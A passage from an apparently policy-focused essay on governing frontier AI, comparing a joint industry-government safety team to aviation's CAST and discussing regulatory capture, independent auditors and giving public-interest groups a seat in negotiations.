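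Ansari also rates how useful 20 ways of controlling AI systems in use would be under different forms of governance. Seven could be central tools for a national regulator, but only one, making models' written reasoning available for others to monitor, could be central for an industry that regulates itself. This difference is partly due to his definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent certifiers. It would also exclude a team like CAST, which has a regulator as a member.

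Aviation does not fully separate regulating from operating, since the FAA regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control. The US government has a similar conflict over AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. A Pentagon official is now designing the system for reporting incidents. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

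Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under public oversight, partly because government agencies struggle to match private salaries. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. At the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can do that yet.

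### Capture and a seat for the public

One argument against a joint safety team is that it gives companies regular, private access to officials, which risks regulatory capture. Capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In the classic account, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, a company has a lot at stake in each rule and will spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the details.

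Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. AI Central argues that the accord's four layers of internal controls match what the largest developers already do. If Congress turned them into law, those companies would comply at little extra cost, while smaller competitors would have to build the same controls from scratch. Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson has also called the big developers' safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors. A rule can help incumbents and still be worth having, so this suspicion alone is no reason to reject it. The hazard-level plan would tie the duties to how dangerous a model is, which should spare small companies with less dangerous models.

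In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed to remedy capture by giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies and the same right to sue them. A company would then have to win over two parties instead of one. It might still capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the seat.

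CAST has no such member, and the families of the Colgan crash victims got their changes through Congress instead. If they had sat on CAST, they could have objected earlier to stall training being voluntary. But because CAST decides by consensus, the airlines could still have refused to make it compulsory.

Nguyen's Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a similar but weaker arrangement for AI. He expects the six companies that signed the accord to form a self-regulatory organisation, and warns that nobody will trust them if they alone decide what safety means. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms and has public-interest directors on its board to guard against capture by the industry. For AI, he would add public-interest groups, government laboratories, and banks and health companies that use the models. They would only advise,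 but if the companies rejected their advice, the advisers could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

The right to go public conflicts with the way CAST works, since its members expect one another to keep their opinions private. A public-interest member bound by that rule could appear to support weak measures it had opposed, and be unable to say so. But if it could publish everything, the companies might stop talking. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a compromise, since it lets METR publicly dispute the company's redactions without revealing the redacted material. A public-interest member could likewise publish its own vote and reasons while keeping company data and other members' remarks confidential.
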